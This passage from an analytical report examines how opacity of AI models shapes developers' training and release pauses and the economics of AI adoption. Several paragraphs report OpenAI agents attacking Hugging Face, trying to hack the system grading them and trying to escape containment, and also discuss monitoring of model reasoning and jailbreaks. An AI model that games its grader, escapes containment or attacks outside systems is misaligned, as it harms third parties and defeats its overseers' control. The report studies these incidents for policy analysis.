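| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Security of the model's weights; quality of its alignment |
| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Need for better filters against misuse |
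| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Risk that AI speeds up its own development too much |

The dates for Anthropic are announcement dates. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success.

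Weight security has the least to do with limited understanding of models. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who steals them has the model. A developer that could explain every weight would still need the same security. Better understanding might even make a theft worse, if the thief also got notes on how to remove the model's safeguards.

Alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend, has much more to do with it. In his November essay, Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, "how well we can look inside it" and whether they are willing to hold it back. Better interpretability would therefore help Anthropic decide whether the next model was ready to train. But the company can also improve alignment by changing the training and watching the results. Amodei doesn't mention interpretability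 in his explanation of the delay, and he stressed that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. He might postpone the run again if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

OpenAI responded to an incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, which it cites in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Amodei's September essay adds that the agents involved also tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody had asked for any of this. OpenAI had not foreseen it either, which is a fairly direct consequence of not understanding what a model has learned to do.

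Much of the remedy, however, was containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its isolated test environments, network access and permissions. The company also planned more alignment research and more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. This monitoring is a substitute for looking inside the models, but it works less well on Astra than on its predecessor.

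The September pause also began with a containment failure. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI responded: it cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Like the bank's cap on payments, these steps limit the damage but don't explain why the model might cause it. If researchers could have predicted that the model would try to get out of containment, OpenAI might not have needed to stop all training for eleven days.

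The risk of misuse depends mainly on what customers might do with a model that works very well. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This danger comes from a skill that testers have measured. OpenAI still released the model on September 3 with stronger safeguards, so the finding led to conditions on its use rather than a long delay.

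Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of its new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wants safety and security measures to keep up with development. It wants to improve the filters meant to stop people from using the models to do harm.

Developers' limited understanding of their models makes misuse harder to prevent. Users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks. Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers could discover jailbreaks only by trying them, but that a developer who could look inside a model might block all of them systematically. If he is right, better interpretability would allow Anthropic to release powerful models sooner. Anthropic would still have to decide who should get a model that is extremely good at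 hacking, because many legitimate security experts would ask the model for the same help as criminals would.

The 14-day wait addresses another danger: that developers will use each new model to build a better one faster than people can follow. In September, Amodei warned that this process could outpace "our ability to understand and control these systems". Of Anthropic's stated reasons, this comes closest to a complaint about opacity. Two weeks gives researchers some time to examine a model before they rely on it, but hardly enough to explain how it works.

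### Safety cases for models in training

OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, like those Waymo prepares before it releases new driving software. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI attributes this difficulty to the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability.

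That phrase describes something very close to opacity. Aircraft engineers can argue from their design, but a language model has no comparable design.

A developer that wants to justify a training run has to make an argument about a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas Waymo can test its software before releasing it and compare the results with hundreds of millions of miles of earlier driving. The developer can study smaller or earlier models and assume that the next one will be similar, but OpenAI is worried about abilities that appear for the first time. Interpretability might help by revealing those abilities partway through training, before they affect the model's behaviour. Until it can do that, the developer can make a much stronger case that its containment will hold than that the model won't try to escape.

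Opacity would be a bigger problem for developers if governments started to require such arguments. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block releases, and even internal training, when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. A developer without good evidence might then have to wait, however much money it had. Each company now decides for itself when the evidence is good enough.

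### How much time the delays bought

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and then start the run with better ones.

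Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. The wait would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, so the difference between two days and two weeks is more informative than either number.

A second calculation gives a similar result. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. Research slows only a little during each wait because the developer can still use its previous model, which is nearly as good. But the calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so it is not independent confirmation.

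Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic could lose its lead over OpenAI in a six-week delay that barely changes when the world's most advanced AI arrives. Customers could also notice a pause in general releases that doesn't affect what Anthropic's researchers use internally, and that pause would delay adoption but not the development of more powerful models.

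Some readers doubt that the training delay is a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should make such claims easier to check.

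The delays seem to have changed what developers spend on more than how much they spend. OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether would be "infeasible and undesirable". Computers that aren't pretraining a new model can run experiments or serve customers, so a short pause gives a company little reason to cancel a data centre.

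In April 2025, Amodei suggested that the United States and its allies might use up part of a one- or two-year lead over China to advance interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Anthropic intends to use six weeks, or between 6% and 12% of such a lead, mainly to guard model weights and improve alignment.

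## Effects on productivity and growth

Nobody has measured how much output an economy loses because AI models are opaque. The loss depends on which tasks AI isn't used for because of its opacity, how much it would have saved on those tasks, and how much the rest of the economy relies on them. With the same hypothetical figures for the first two factors, the loss can be about 1% of output or almost 9%, depending on the third.

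### A loss in proportion to costs

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's share of spending. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), output falls by 2% when a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive.

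Suppose opacity keeps AI out of tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs, and AI would have made those tasks 25% cheaper. Output is then about 1.25% (5% × 25%) lower than it would have been. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States, that is $375 billion a year. If the loss builds up over ten years, it lowers annual growth by about an eighth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice in the national accounts.

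Opacity could lower output by nearly as much even if it didn't stop firms from using AI for any task. In the earlier loan example, extra review to guard against hidden faults used up to a fifth of what AI could have saved. If AI could cut costs by 25% in tasks that make up 20% of firms' costs, and firms spent a fifth of the saving on such review, output would be 1% lower than without the review.

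Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's rule to AI as a whole and found that it would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Acemoglu lowers this to less than 0.53% because tasks with no objective measure of success are hard for AI to learn. A 1.25% loss from opacity would be about twice the gain he estimates from AI. Acemoglu relied on studies of much weaker models than today's, so his estimate is probably too low now, but anyone who expects modest gains from AI should also expect only a small loss from opacity.

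### When other tasks have to wait

Hulten's rule works for small changes, but if AI transforms most of the economy, the tasks where it can't be used may matter far more than their original share of costs suggests.

Suppose a lender's output depends equally on preparing loan applications and approving them. AI makes preparation ten times as productive, but opacity keeps approval in human hands. How well more of one task makes up for less of the other is called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the staff and equipment for each task stay fixed, and the tasks become a and b times as productive, output is multiplied by:

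[½a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b). A tenfold improvement in preparation alone raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the original. If AI improves both tasks tenfold, output rises tenfold.

The elasticity accounts for most of that difference:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if one task improves tenfold | Most that improving one task can achieve |
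|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| Infinite (either task will do) | 5.5 times | No limit |

At 0.5, even instant, free preparation could at most double the lender's output, because applications would pile up waiting for approval. The gain also depends on whether staff can change tasks. If the lender can retrain its application preparers to approve loans, output rises to 2.3 times its original level instead of 1.8, and the limit is four times instead of two.

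The same formula shows where Hulten's rule goes wrong. With σ = 0.5, keeping AI out of the tasks that make up 5% of costs lowers output by 1.25%, as before, if nothing else changes. If AI has already made everything else ten times as productive, keeping it out lowers output by 8.6%, or by about 4% if workers can move into the tasks that AI hasn't improved. The output lost to opacity can therefore grow as AI gets better, even if the tasks closed to AI stay the same.

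Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 in their model of US growth. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Part of their evidence comes from computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%. A low elasticity would produce this pattern, because extra computing is worth little without the work that people still have to do. They also cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates put an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

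Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. In Jones and Tonetti's most extreme scenario, incomes grow explosively by about 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links. If limited understanding of AI models meant that people still had to do even a few essential tasks, it could prevent this explosive growth.

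When limited understanding of AI keeps it from being used for a task, that task doesn't necessarily hold back the rest of the economy. If AI can't fly airliners, for example, flights stay about as expensive as they are now, and people can spend more of their money on other things. But if AI can't release payments, every business that is waiting for its money may have to wait longer.

### Short and long delays

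Jones and Tonetti also find that when automation is gradual, switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when machines become just as cheap as people. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. If US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023.

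On this reasoning, a bank that waits a year for better evidence about a model loses very little. If it waits ten years, a machine that improves 3% a year faster than the bank's staff could do the task about 26% more cheaply than they do. A ten-year delay in automating tasks worth 5% of costs would lower output by about 1.3%, almost the same as in the first calculation.

Short delays are much more expensive if AI can already do the task at a fraction of the human cost. This may be common with language models, because a single release can take them from being useless at a task to doing it far more cheaply than a person.

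### Slow diffusion in high-stakes work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Few used random forests, and none used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

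They think safety is a major reason, because testers find it harder to anticipate everything that could happen in use when models are more complex and "less intelligible". They don't sell AI, but their view is close to Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work.

The main example supports the claim less well, because Epic's sepsis warning system used a simple formula that the company kept secret. The formula took account of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. An outside statistician with a list of the inputs could probably have spotted the problem.

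Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow progress even if AI were perfectly safe. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. The gains showed up in the statistics nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Engineers understood electric motors well throughout, so a similar delay with AI would not show that limited understanding of the models caused it.

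They also don't think people should have to approve every AI decision. This requirement removes most of the benefit of automation, so employees end up approving everything without real review, or their firm loses business to a less careful one. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, most of which work even on models that nobody can explain. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

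Even as models have improved, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows for an exception if there is a sudden break, such as AI starting to improve itself. In an online note, Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster. People still have to do the work that nobody can write down as a task.

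### Waiting to learn about the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology does more harm than good, and some of the sectors using it then can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch to the new technology when:

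αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the probability that the technology is dangerous (μ), the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive (λ), the chance that the sector gets stuck (η) and the total future loss of a stuck sector. That total depends on the damage (δ), the growth rates of the two technologies (g_N and g_O) and the rate at which society discounts the future (ρ).

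In one example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, a 5% chance each year, and half of the sectors would get stuck with the technology. The new technology starts out as good as the old one but improves by 2.6% a year instead of 2%. After 20 years without a disaster, it is 12.7% better, and the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 8.4%. In the safest sector, the damage would just cancel out everything the new technology produced, so a sector that got stuck would lose the output it could have had from the old technology, which has a present value of 50 years' production. The expected loss is 8.4% × 5% × 50% × 50, or 10.5% of a year's output, which is less than the 12.7% gain, so the sector should switch. The most dangerous sectors should wait about 40 years.

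If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. More powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a delay takes away only a small part of such large future gains.

These numbers are guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Their concern was more with misuse than opacity, but people who understood a model better would also have a better idea of how dangerous it was. An audit that justified lowering the chance of danger from 20% to 8.4% would be as reassuring as 20 years without a disaster.

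Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which makes waiting look better than it is. Waymo, for example, could not have shown that its cars were safe without driving them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about the dangers, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

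Their slow timetable is a recommendation, and they expect firms to move faster than it because firms bear only part of the damage. Banks that adopt AI slowly might be following something like the recommended path, or might just have old computer systems.

### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that as AI makes work almost free to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can check. Suppose an expert works 2,000 hours a year, and each report takes four hours to write and one to check. The expert can produce 400 reports a year. If AI does the writing, the expert can check 2,000. A faster model would not raise that number, but cutting the checking time to 15 minutes would raise it to 8,000.

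Catalini and colleagues think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on first because people can check the results in seconds. They are most worried about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because competition pushes firms to use AI for it anyway, and mistakes build up unnoticed and cause problems later.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the number of capable checkers to shrink. Junior employees become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over that work. They cite a study in which employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Firms may not be able to hire outside checkers either. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that checkers need to know the firm's own work, and that the uncertain cost of checking helps to explain why regulated sectors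 have been slow to adopt voice-operated AI.

Opacity is only one reason people check AI outputs. A law firm would check a contract even if it were drafted by a trusted colleague who could explain their reasoning. Interpretability would save the most time if it showed which outputs were likely to be wrong, so that people could check only those.

Ahuja's tests of language models suggest that AI might also make checking much cheaper. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose no AI checker can detect 5% of a model's errors, and each checker independently catches 90% of the rest. One checker misses 14.5% of all errors and three together miss 5.1%, but adding more checkers can't bring the share below 5%.

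A proof checker or a bank's own account records don't have those blind spots, so checking should become easy in programming and bookkeeping sooner than in work such as hiring, where even people may not know for years whether a decision was right.

### Steam engines and anaesthesia

People have often used technologies before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. Scientists still disagree about exactly how anaesthetics make people unconscious.

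In both cases, users could see immediately whether the technology had worked. People could also address the dangers without much theory. Exploding steamboat boilers killed thousands of Americans in the 19th century, and in 1852 Congress required inspections and pressure tests and limited boiler pressure. Inspectors could find a weak boiler without knowing thermodynamics. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries where companies neglected safety until regulation forced them to bear the cost.

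However, steam is a poor example of rapid progress. Nicholas Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830. Early engines burned so much coal that few businesses besides coal mines could afford to run them. A better theory of how the engines worked might have helped, although engineers made most of the later improvements by trial and error.

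Anaesthesia spread much faster because it spared patients agony during surgery. In January 1848, only months after doctors started using chloroform, it killed 15-year-old Hannah Greener during a minor operation on her toe. Doctors argued about the cause for decades but kept using chloroform. Each such mistake harmed one patient, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Anaesthesia is therefore a better guide to AI that advises one doctor at a time than to AI that runs payment systems.

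### Hidden faults and a large accident

If opacity hides dangerous faults, it could lead firms to use too much AI, and growth would suffer later. Suppose firms use AI in the tasks worth 5% of costs, and output is 1.25% higher each year as a result. But a hidden fault creates a 5% chance each year of an accident that costs 30% of a year's output. The average loss is 1.5% a year, which is more than the gain, so the economy would be better off without AI in those tasks. There is still a 60% chance that ten years will pass without an accident, in which case the national accounts will show only the gain.

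By some estimates, the 2007–09 financial crisis cost the United States even more than an accident that large would. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. AI has to improve nearly every link in a chain before output rises much, while someone who uses AI to break one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

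An accident could also turn the public and regulators against AI, as happened with nuclear power. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but opposition grew and new safety rules made reactors more expensive. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within about a year and Germany closed eight of its 17 almost immediately, although most of these reactors had nothing wrong with them.

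The comparison is less convincing as an argument about opacity, because physicists understood nuclear fission well. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators didn't know that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, although Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983. Better instruments and more openness would have helped, and AI firms can provide both without progress in interpretability.

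Accidents were only one reason that nuclear power stalled. US utilities had cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Other power stations could easily replace reactors, but governments will find AI harder to give up if it becomes much cheaper than the alternatives.

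Governments would also find AI harder to shut down than nuclear reactors, which are large, licensed facilities, because anyone can copy an AI model whose weights are public. A backlash would probably have the most effect in banks, hospitals and transport, where regulators already decide what firms may do. Employees would keep using chatbots. Past incidents have mostly hurt the companies responsible. Cruise closed while Waymo expanded, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for only a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. These incidents were far less serious than Fukushima, however.

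A serious accident could lead governments to keep AI out of half the economy's tasks for ten years. If machines would otherwise have improved 3% a year faster than people, output at the end would be about 13% lower than without the restriction. That is ten times the loss from keeping AI out of 5% of tasks for the same period. A small chance of such a backlash could therefore justify considerable caution now.

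### What each position predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about where AI will spread, how much firms will let it decide and how long this will take.

| Position | Sectors | Autonomy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slowest where mistakes do the most harm | People keep control through audits, monitoring and limits | Decades, even where AI is safe |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The least dangerous should go first, but firms may choose a different order | Uses that can't be reversed should wait longest | Slow at first, then faster if no disaster happens |
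| Catalini and colleagues | Fastest where people can check results quickly | Firms give up checking when it costs too much | Measured output rises quickly, and losses appear later |
| Use comes before understanding | Fast wherever results are easy to see, even if the stakes are high | Grows as AI builds up a good record | No need to wait for interpretability |
| Opacity leads to overuse | Fast even where faults are hard to see | Grows too far, until an accident leads to strict limits | Rapid growth, then a sudden setback |

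Large US companies don't yet provide a clear test. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the companies' annual reports and found that 21% had AI in full production use or deeply built into their business in 2025, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of these users. Adoption elsewhere was slow but accelerating. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend this pattern, but new technologies often spread slowly at first even when nobody fears a disaster. The companies that used AI the most had no more revenue per employee than others, which fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's long delay and Catalini and colleagues' worry about work that only looks productive.

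Tasks with high stakes and clear results suggest that stakes alone don't determine how quickly AI spreads. If they did, driverless taxis should be spreading more slowly than AI that decides whom to hire. Driverless taxis took about two decades to develop, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but Waymo is now expanding quickly with software that nobody can fully explain. It can do so largely because crashes are easy to count.

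A breakthrough in interpretability would test Amodei's claim more directly. If opacity is holding firms back, they should soon let AI do more by itself in high-stakes work, even if its measured error rate stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much less to change, because firms would still have to reorganise their work. If firms have been using AI too much, some should use it less after learning more about how it works.
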